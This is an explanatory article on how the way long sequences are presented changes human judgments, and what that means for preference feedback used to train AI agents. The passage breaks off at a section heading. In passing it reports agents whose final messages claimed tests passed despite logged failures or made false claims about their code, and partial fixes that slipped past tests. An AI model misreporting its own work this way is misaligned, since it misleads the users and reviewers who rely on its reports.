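# How presentation changes people's judgments of long sequences of outcomes, and what this means for feedback on AI agent trajectories

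## Long agent trajectories and how people's preferences over them are collected

People sometimes have to compare long sequences of outcomes as wholes, such as two courses of medical treatment or two years of investment returns. Their preference can change when someone cuts the same sequence at a different point, graphs it, rewords it or replaces it with a summary. Psychologists have studied these shifts mostly with pain, films, money and meals. The shifts now also matter to developers of artificial intelligence, because they train AI agents partly on human judgments of what the agents did, and the records people must judge have grown very long.

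### What a trajectory contains, and how long it is

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions, what it observed and the resulting state. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a coding assistant's trajectory includes the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls, file edits and checks, its final response and the final state of the code. For an agent that operates a computer through its screen, *OSReward* (2026) pairs a screenshot at each step with the agent's written thought and its action. The trajectory also includes the agent's closing message, which describes its work and can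 be wrong. In some of the runs reviewed in *AgentLens*, the agent's final report described tests as passing although the logs recorded failed checks.

The usual measure of how much agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports from the update that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%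 under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon describes how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

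The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which cover coding, travel-planning and web tasks, average 156 recorded steps. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a user gives corrections and new requirements during a coding session, one of the longest runs took more than 1,000 steps. Systems define steps differently, so the amount of text is a better measure of how much work a reader faces. Failed runs of search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average about 65,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take a little over three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The raw logs of coding agents in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) average three million characters, roughly ten times as much text.

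Few raters, the people who score or compare trajectories, can read that much for every label. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators spent about 20 minutes on each trajectory in one benchmark and 30 in another, even though a language model had already flagged the errors they were checking. Labeling for *OSReward* took roughly 800 human hours, with three annotators per trajectory and further rounds of review. Research teams therefore have a model examine each trajectory first. In *SearchAuditor*, a model proposes the regions where the error may lie, and in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafts the whole annotation. In both projects, people then check the model's output against the trajectory.

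People who collect preferences often go further and show only the finished product, without the agent's steps. Participants in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) play two finished games and vote for the better one. Annotators in *LH-Bench* (2026) see two finished user interfaces side by side. Both projects hide which system built each product and randomize the products' order or position, so their designers already treat position as a possible source of distortion. But these votes compare only the products, so they don't reflect a careless or destructive step unless it damaged the product.

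People can also disagree about where a run went wrong even when they have the whole record. Zhang and colleagues asked master's and doctoral students in computer science to find the earliest decisive error in each run, giving them the complete history and factual summaries written by a model to help them navigate it. Two people who annotated the same run named the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% they were more than 20 steps apart. Podivilov and colleagues, who build a coding assistant, call such grading "exhausting and error-prone", though they base this on small, informal experiments. *Failure as a Process* reports much better agreement, between 0.78 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Its runs were shorter, and its two annotators started from the same model-written draft, which may have shaped their labels and so account for part of the agreement.

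### From a comparison to a trained agent

Developers use human judgment because they often cannot write down a formula for good work. For example, no automatic check can establish that documentation is readable and well scoped, but a person can usually tell which of two drafts is better. To train an agent on such judgments, developers show a rater two of its trajectories, or a segment of each (a continuous part shown on its own), and record the rater's choice as a preference label. They use many of these labels to train a reward model, which scores behaviour. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the agent until its behaviour scores higher. The agent then produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

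The modern form of this method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to two groups working independently in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues say that their way of asking people for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea at a larger scale, training deep neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots with feedback from non-experts on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward formula.

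Their raters watched very short clips and averaged three to five seconds per query. The reviews in *Counsel* took several hundred times as long. The tasks differ, since one group chose between clips and the other checked flagged errors, but the gap gives some idea of how much the material has changed since the method was first developed.

An invented example shows how a choice becomes a number. Two agents each get six steps to work through a list of independent faults in an online shop. Agent A fixes six ordinary bugs, each worth 3 to the shop. Agent B makes two cosmetic fixes worth 1 each, then overwrites some customers' saved addresses and never restores them, a step worth −2. It then makes two more cosmetic fixes, also worth 1 each, and repairs the crash that had stopped customers from paying, which is worth 5. In a variant of B, the agent then logs out of the server, a seventh step worth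 0.

| Trajectory | Step values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 |
| B | 1, 1, −2, 1, 1, 5 | 7 |
| B with a neutral closing step | 1, 1, −2, 1, 1, 5, 0 | 7 |

A step value is how good or bad one step is by the standard the feedback is meant to measure, here the benefit to the shop. In an invented case the values are known. In a real one nobody observes them, and the reward model has to infer them from choices. For that it needs a preference model, an assumed rule by which a rater's values produce labels. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

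$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^A$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the rater prefers A to B, $r_t^A$ is the value of step $t$ in trajectory A, and $R(A)$ is the sum of these values over A's $T$ steps. $R(B)$ is the same sum for B, and $e$ is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

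The difference between A and B is 11, so the formula predicts that the rater will choose B about once in 60,000 comparisons. People are less consistent than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing A to 95%.

Training then searches for step values that make the recorded choices likely. Each stored comparison consists of the two segments and a pair of weights, $\mu(A)$ and $\mu(B)$. The preferred segment gets a weight of 1 and the other 0, a tie gives each a half, and pairs that the rater could not compare drop out. The reward model minimizes

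$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu(A) \log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where the sum runs over all stored comparisons. The loss is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the choice that the rater in fact made.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives A and B equal totals and the rater picks A. Raising the value of any step in A or lowering the value of any step in B then reduces the loss at the same rate, because every step has the same weight in its total. A single label therefore contains no information about which step decided the rater's choice. Training on it lowers the values of overwriting the addresses and repairing the payment page, both in B, equally. The model can learn different values for them only from many comparisons in which such steps appear alongside different steps.

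Adding a constant to the value of every step does not affect a comparison between two segments with the same number of steps, because the constant cancels. If one segment is longer, the constant is added once more for each extra step, which can change the comparison. The logout in the longer version of B is therefore neutral only if zero on the scale means "neither helped nor harmed", and comparisons between segments of equal length cannot establish where that zero point lies.

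The formula is still in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up predicted step values over each clip and applies the formula to the totals. *3D GameDev Arena* uses the same curve to rank systems, but gives each system a single strength instead of summing over steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) points out that developers can also use preferences between whole trajectories without the full training cycle, for example to pick the best of several attempts. Other preference models exist, and the choice among them depends on what the judgment should measure.

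### Presentation effects and sequence effects

The formula has no term for how a trajectory looked to the rater or when things happened in it. People respond to both, and the two kinds of response need to be treated differently.

A presentation effect is a change in judgment caused by how a trajectory is shown, when what happened in it is the same. Suppose a rater prefers agent A to agent B after reading their logs, but prefers B after seeing the same steps as a graph. At most one of these labels can reflect what the rater values in the agents' work. Any use of the labels assumes that the same content gets the same judgment, and here it doesn't. A single reversal is weak evidence of a presentation effect, because a rater who is close to indifferent will sometimes switch for no reason. A display can also change a judgment by hiding information, as when the graph shows a small dip where the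 log showed lost addresses. That is still a presentation effect, but the fix is to restore the missing information.

A sequence effect is a change in judgment caused by when good and bad events happened, even if their total is the same. If the payment repair moves to the front of B, the step values become 5, 1, 1, −2, 1, 1. The total is still 7, so under the formula this version is as likely as the original to be preferred to A. A rater who likes one version better than the other departs from the formula but has not necessarily made a mistake. The shop's owner may want the payment page working as early as possible, or may prefer the agent that finished strongly because its latest work seems the best guide to its next. We can't tell from the label alone whether such a preference is considered or an accident of memory.

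Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that leaving time out of the sum could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen, and they thought an explicit discount would also be reasonable. The version in Kaufmann and colleagues multiplies each step's value by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, once for every earlier step, so that later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, B scores about 4.6 in its original order and about 6.5 with the payment repair first. This kind of discount can represent the owner who wants the repair early, but it ranks the two orders the wrong way round for the owner who values a strong finish.

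A lower rating for the version of B that ends with the neutral logout could be either effect. If the agent logged out only in that version, the two versions are different trajectories with the same total, and the lower rating is a sequence effect. If the agent logged out in both cases but one display stopped a line earlier, the lower rating is a presentation effect caused by the display's design.

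Anyone who collects feedback on long trajectories makes several such design choices, knowingly or not. They choose what the judgment should measure and whether to ask for one overall verdict, which can depend heavily on the most intense moment and the last one (the peak-end rule). They choose whether the rater sees whole trajectories, segments or single steps, and in what order. They choose a format, such as a list of numbers, a graph, a log or a video, and the words that describe gains and losses. They choose whether the rater reads the record itself or a summary, and whether the agent or someone else writes the summary. They also choose when the rater judges the trajectory. A rater who scores B on the day of the repair knows only that customers can pay again, while one who scores it a month later may also know how many parcels went to the wrong address.

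## Deciding what the judgment should measure

A label is distorted only relative to what it should have measured, so the people collecting labels have to decide that before they can look for distortions. Suppose a rater reads the logs of the two shop agents and prefers B, even though B's step values add up to less than A's. If labels are meant to follow the sum, this one is an error. But the rater may have been judging something else, such as which agent copes better after a mistake.

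The judgment could measure the sum of the step values. It could also measure the final state the agent left behind, which in B's case is a shop where customers can pay again but some parcels will go to the wrong address. It could measure the quality of the decisions, meaning whether each action made sense given what the agent knew at the time, however it turned out. Or it could measure the shape of the whole trajectory, such as whether things improved and whether a later success made up for an earlier failure.

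### The case for adding up the moments

The most careful argument for summing comes from work on pain and pleasure. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, start from reports of how good or bad each moment of an experience feels, on a scale with a neutral zero. They then ask how the value of the whole experience should depend on those moments, and propose three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged.
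- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part with a better part raises the total, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that a ranking of experiences meets all three conditions exactly when it follows

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the experience, and $v$ is a rescaling that never reverses the order of two feelings and keeps zero at zero. This is a sum over time, and the sum of step values is its equivalent for separate steps.

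It follows that the order of the moments makes no difference, and that adding a wholly bad stretch cannot improve an experience. The second result needs only the first two conditions, because adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, and then making every moment of that stretch worse cannot raise the total.

The rule about bad stretches is useful for finding errors because we only need to know that the extra minute was worse than nothing, not how bad it was. People also seem to accept the rule when they can see that it applies. Kahneman and colleagues report that when people choose between two hypothetical pain records, and the longer is just the shorter plus some extra pain, they almost always pick the shorter. Most break the rule when they judge such records one at a time.

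The third condition is easier to dispute. A strenuous walk is less attractive after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, so the value of the afternoon seems to depend on what came before. Kahneman and colleagues answer that we should measure feelings rather than activities, because how the walk feels already reflects the tiredness. Adding up the momentary values therefore works only if they already include every effect of order. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems both in treating the parts as separable and in ignoring their timing. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) raises the more practical objection that it may be hard to find episodes that we can measure completely and that are fully independent of the episodes around them.

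An agent's steps depend on each other even more. A backup does nothing for the shop when the agent makes it, but it becomes very valuable once the agent overwrites the addresses. Someone scoring the steps must either give all the credit to the later restoration or score the backup by what it makes possible.

### Whether the order can matter in itself

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman (1991) rejects judging a life by summing the values of its moments, even when those values are right. He describes two lives. One begins with deprivation and setbacks and rises to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and slides into misery. We can match each moment in one life to an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal, yet Velleman expects most people to think the improving life better. He claims only that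 this verdict is reasonable to consider, whereas summing rules it out from the start.

Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties. He suspects that the politician wouldn't care which decade it was, but would care whether the success rewarded years of effort or came before a downfall. Similarly, ten troubled years of marriage count differently if the couple works through their problems than if they divorce and the years were wasted, even if they are just as happy from day to day afterward.

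In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Fletcher describes the standard reply from philosophers who think only the moments count, which is that people who prefer the improving life have not really kept the sums equal. These people may tacitly assume that success feels better, or misery worse, to an adult than to a child. Velleman is unconvinced, because people explaining their preference would talk about the trend, not about how intense feelings are in old age. That is fairly weak evidence, since people can make an assumption without mentioning it when asked for their reasons.

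Many people who think that more than the sum matters still don't value the upward slope itself. According to Fletcher, *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) argues that the slope matters as a sign that the events of a life fit together in a valuable way. Fletcher argues that well-being at the end of a life counts for more than well-being at any other point. If he is right, someone who gives the last part extra weight has not necessarily misremembered the rest.

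### What carries over to an agent's work

Kahneman and colleagues limit their argument to cases where we have already decided that experience is what matters. In most agent work, it isn't. Nobody experiences the steps of B's run as a patient experiences a medical procedure, so a step matters mainly for its lasting effect. If every step value stands for a lasting change in the shop, the sum of the values agrees with the final state. For example, overwriting the addresses (−2) and restoring them (+2) add up to zero and leave the shop unchanged.

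They differ on harms that leave no trace in the finished product, such as an hour when the payment page was down or strangers could see customers' addresses. A rater who sees only the finished shop cannot count these harms. The rule that a bad addition never helps still holds for real damage, but a step that looks bad in a log may not be bad. A failed test can be the most useful event in a run if the agent learns from it what to fix.

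People who work with a coding assistant all day are an exception, because they sit through the steps. Podivilov and colleagues built their benchmark around this experience. Its model judges score how pleasant a session was separately from its end result, and give separate scores for following instructions, avoiding fixable failures and using tools well. A developer can then see whether a run did badly because the code was wrong or because the agent was tiresome to work with.

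Velleman's argument applies less well to agents. He finds it absurd to think of a happy childhood as credit in the bank that later misfortune can only draw down. But that picture is roughly right for an agent whose repairs last, because six fixed bugs stay fixed whatever comes next. The end of a run matters because the final state persists, so a closing logout deserves no extra weight merely for coming last. The idea that a pattern can be a sign of something else does apply to agents. An agent that notices and repairs its own error may handle the next error well too. A developer choosing an agent for future work has good reason to care about that, but it is a reason to judge the agent's decisions.

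Even when the final state is the standard, seeing the steps can help reviewers judge it. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers looked for problems in 339 pieces of agent-written code. They found 23.0% of the known problems when they saw only the code changes and the surrounding project, and 25.9% when they also saw the full trajectory. Four other methods presented or used the trajectory more selectively, and the best of them found 30.4%. In one case, the coding agent had written that its new function would still respect developers' custom settings. This gave the reviewer a specific claim to test, and it turned out to be false. However, the full trajectory helped in only four of the six set-ups, and the study didn't test human reviewers.

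### How far the standards diverge in practice

The choice among the standards would matter little if they nearly always agreed. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of disagreement in *AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation*, a separate project from the *AgentLens* of Podivilov and colleagues. They examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had fixed a real software issue well enough to pass its tests, so all the runs are equal by that measure of the final state.

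To score how the agents reached their results, Sahoo and colleagues labelled each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. They also merged other passing runs of the same task into a map of successful routes, because comparison with a single reference path penalises legitimate alternatives, as *DynSTEER* (2026) points out. A run scored well if it covered a known route and moved through the work in a sensible order. They call a passing run with a low score a Lucky Pass, and found 122 of these, or 10.7%.

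| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Short run with no checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Not all of these runs show a conflict between process and result. The 15 valid but unusual runs may have nothing wrong with them. The 41 partial fixes have a defective final state, which better tests would have caught. In the other 66 runs, or 5.8% of those that passed, the result may have been fine but the process was poor. This share also depends on the cutoff, which Sahoo and colleagues based on the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot.

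The differences between models are harder to dismiss. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and all eight models changed rank when Sahoo and colleagues ordered them by process score instead of pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third place to sixth. A team could therefore choose a different agent from the same runs depending on whether it judged them by results or by process.

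Standards can also differ in how they treat the timing of progress. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared pairs of trajectories by formula, without human raters, across five families of benchmarks. When success was the only criterion, 74.9% of comparisons were ties. Counting partial progress by the end reduced ties to 49.7%. When two agents got equally far, Diaz then favored the one that got there sooner, which reduced ties to about 35%.

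Different rules can satisfy that principle. Suppose agent X completes 40% of a task by step 2 and all of it by step 8, while agent Y completes 40% by step 6 and all of it by step 10. One of Diaz's rules compares the agents at the highest level of progress that they reached at different times. Here that level is completion, which X reached first, so the rule favours X. Another rule compares arrival times at every level and also favours X. But a rule that compares how long each stretch of progress took favours Y, because Y needed four steps for the last 60% and X needed six.

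Fewer ties make an evaluation more sensitive, but they don't show that it measures the right thing. Diaz ran a test with known answers by adding increasing amounts of noise to an ideal agent's behaviour in simple simulated worlds. The timing rules ordered over 94% of pairs correctly, while success alone ordered only 12.8% correctly. But noise tends to slow an agent down, so the test favours rules that reward speed. Diaz notes that a preference for early progress may be wrong in some domains. It is also nearly the opposite of the preference for improvement in Velleman's two lives. Because the rules assume that progress never falls, they can't directly score a run like B's, where the agent destroyed something along the way.

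### Regret and change in expected return

To train on any of these standards, a developer has to turn it into a preference model. The usual formula uses the sum, $R(A)$. Two alternatives also account for what the agent could have done, and both value a situation by its prospects. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total value expected from state $s$ onward if the agent acts as well as possible, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$.

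Regret measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent took. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is the best one, and each worse action adds regret. Regret comes closest to measuring the quality of decisions.

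Change in expected return adds the prospects at the end of the segment to what the agent collected, and subtracts the prospects at the start:

$$\Delta(A) = R(A) + V^*(s_{T+1}) - V^*(s_1)$$

This measure combines the sum of the outcomes with the value of the final state, which depends on what that state makes possible. A backup gets credit as soon as the agent makes it, provided that the backup improves the shop's prospects.

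The probability that the rater prefers A to B then has the same form as before, with a different quantity inside:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta(A) - \Delta(B))}}$$

Suppose an agent in the shop has three steps left. It can make cosmetic fixes worth 1 each, or it can repair the payment page, which is worth 5 but first takes two preparatory steps worth 0. The repair is the better plan, because three cosmetic fixes are worth only 3 in total. But a rater who sees only the first two steps compares a segment with two cosmetic fixes, which sums to 2, with a segment of preparation, which sums to 0. If the rater judges by these sums, the probability of preferring the cosmetic fixes is 88%.

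After the cosmetic fixes, the last step can add only 1, so the change in expected return is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. After the preparation, the last step can add 5, so the change is 0 + 5 − 5 = 0. Regret gives the same ranking. The first cosmetic fix has a regret of 2 because it leaves too little time for the payment repair, and the second fix has no regret. Under either measure, the rater prefers the preparation with probability 88%.

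The two alternatives can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can either leave a database alone, which is worth 0, or run an untested conversion that is equally likely to be worth 4 or −10, an average of −3. The table shows a run in which the agent chose the conversion and got 4, alongside the earlier example.

| What the agent did | Sum | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
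| Two cosmetic fixes | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Two steps preparing the repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untested conversion that happened to work | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Left the database alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lucky gamble ranks above leaving the database alone by the sum and by the change in expected return, but below it by regret, because it was a bad decision when the agent made it. A developer who wants agents to stop taking such risks needs labels based on regret.

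Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car. The first ends just before the car hits a brick wall, and in the second the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the scrape has been penalised so far. In their experiment with a simple delivery game, regret predicted online workers' choices better than the sum did.

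All three models rank two trajectories the same way if chance plays no part and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The choice of model therefore matters most for segments and for tasks that involve chance. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best available action. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where raters lack expertise, and people reading long coding logs often lack it.

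### Getting raters to apply the chosen standard

If a developer picks a preference model and raters judge by something else, the developer misinterprets their labels in training. One remedy is to change the preference model to fit the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to influence raters to judge as the preference model assumes.

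Their participants compared pairs of short paths in a delivery game on a grid. A vehicle loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the game. Before comparing paths, participants learned these values and drove the vehicle themselves on practice maps. Because everyone had learned the same values, the researchers could calculate which path was better by each standard and test whether an intervention made people more likely to choose it.

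The first intervention showed each path's sum or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of paths. The second intervention taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and use it in their judgments, and changed the question to match. In a follow-up, participants received the same training but then judged paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values.

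The third intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by the sum, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgment by change in expected return.

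| Intervention | Intended standard | People (intervention / control) | Shift toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Sum | 39 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Displayed number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
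| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
| Question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Small but significant (p < 0.05) |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significant |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant |

Displaying the number worked for both standards, but a developer who could calculate it would already know the values the feedback is supposed to reveal. Training is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect it failed for regret in the new game because participants were tired after learning a harder calculation and then a second set of rules. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained participants already judged largely by regret. Even without training, their choices matched regret more closely than the choices of people trained on the sum matched the sum.

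Rewording the question takes little effort, but the evidence for it is limited. The effect was small even where it was significant, and each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compared individual choices, many of them from the same person, so they may overstate how well the result would hold for other people. The participants also knew the value of every event and could see a whole path at a glance. It is unclear whether a few words would have more or less influence on someone reading a long agent log.

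Rewording a question can also lead raters to apply a different standard from the one intended. In the game with tunnels, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to shift choices toward the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted them toward regret instead. Before collecting labels in bulk, a developer can test the wording on a few pairs where the standards disagree, such as a lucky gamble and a careful refusal.

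## Asking for one overall verdict: the weight of the peak, the end and the length

Most feedback asks for an overall verdict, so even raters who accept the intended standard have to reduce a whole trajectory to one score or choice. A developer who trains on the sum of the step values hopes that raters add up the steps, or do something that gives the same ranking. Studies of pain, films and everyday moods suggest that people rarely do either.

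The best-known account of how people judge a whole experience is the peak-end rule, under which their overall verdict depends on the most intense moment and the last moment. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of the experience has little effect on the verdict.

### The rule as a calculation

The rule is simple enough to apply by hand:

1. Give every moment a value, positive if it was good and negative if it was bad.
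2. Find the value furthest from zero and keep its sign. This is the peak.
3. Take the value of the last moment. This is the end.
4. Average the two.

For a trajectory with $T$ steps, the score is

$$V = \frac{r_{\text{peak}} + r_T}{2}$$

where $r_{\text{peak}}$ is the step value of greatest magnitude and $r_T$ is the value of the last step. The table applies this to the two shop agents and three variants.

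| Trajectory | Total | Average per step | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (six ordinary bug fixes) | 18 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, stopping after three fixes | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B (ends with the payment repair) | 7 | 1.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B with a neutral closing step | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B with the payment repair first | 7 | 1.2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

B now scores higher than A, although its total is less than half of A's and it lost customers' addresses. Adding the logout halves B's score, which puts it below A's. When the Bradley–Terry formula uses these scores instead of the totals, adding the logout lowers the probability that a rater prefers B from 88% to 38%.

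That last step changed nothing in the shop, but the verdict of raters who follow the rule depends on whether the recording stops before or after the logout. These raters also ignore length, so they score an agent that fixes three bugs and stops as highly as one that fixes six.

These results also depend on how we define the end and the peak. Researchers have used the last ten seconds of a film and the last three minutes of a medical procedure as the end. If we use the average of the last two steps as the end, B with the logout scores 3.75 and beats A again.

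When a run contains both good and bad steps, a small change in one step's value can switch the peak from a good step to a bad one. If overwriting the addresses had been worth −4, the payment repair would still be B's peak and B would still score 5. At −6, the damage becomes the peak and the score drops to −0.5. Real raters' verdicts probably don't change so abruptly. Most tests of the rule have used experiences that were pleasant throughout or unpleasant throughout, where this switch can't happen.

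### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students film clips without plots. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about half a minute and another roughly three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. The students moved a slider to report how they felt from moment to moment, then rated their overall pleasure or discomfort on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100.

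Tripling the length raised the average rating of the pleasant clips only from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. Discomfort from the unpleasant clips rose from 55 to 65, but the students had also felt worse and worse as these clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for the peak and the end, length had almost no correlation with the verdicts (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones). The students had noticed the difference in length, estimating that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

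In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the same clips for use in a future video. Half knew about the ranking task before they watched, and half learned of it afterwards and had to rely on memory. For unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among students who knew beforehand and 0.12 among those who didn't. The difference was only marginally significant, but it gives developers some reason to tell raters what they will be asked before they open a log.

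The film study is better evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. Fredrickson and Kahneman chose clips that produced steady feelings, so the worst moment, the last moment and the average moment were often similar. They report that the average feeling during a clip added no information beyond the peak and the end.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) separated the effect of the ending from the rest more cleanly. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. The warmer water still hurt, but less for most of them. Half the students did the longer trial first.

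The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although anyone who wanted less pain should have chosen the short one, because the long one contained all the same pain plus more. Among the 21 students whose reported discomfort had clearly fallen during the extra half minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 had felt little or no relief, and they split almost evenly.

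When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without continuous reports of discomfort, which might have drawn the students' attention to the worst and last moments, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial. Most students in the original experiment also remembered correctly which trial had lasted longer. The researchers concluded that people neglect duration because they don't attend to it when they judge, not because they have forgotten it. They also doubted that anyone would have kept a hand in the warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

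The rule about bad additions can expose this kind of error. A developer could similarly ask raters whether they want an agent to take a particular extra step, then check whether adding the step raises their overall verdict if they wanted it and lowers the verdict if they didn't.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea in a hospital. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, or to one with a gentler ending. In the second group, the doctor left the tip of the camera in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The patients did not know which version they had.

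| Measure | Normal procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall discomfort, rated afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved the overall verdict by half a point. The difference in return rates could be due to chance, since it became significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings. The procedures in the second group lasted only about a minute longer on average, so the trial is better evidence about endings than about length.

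The peak-end score, calculated from the group averages, falls by 0.45, from 5.3 to 4.85. This is close to the half-point change in the verdict, whereas average pain fell by only 0.2. The comparison is rough, because patients rated pain and overall discomfort on different scales, but it suggests that the ending had some extra weight. Across individual patients, however, average pain correlated more strongly with the later verdict (0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) did.

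### Why a plain average explains much of this

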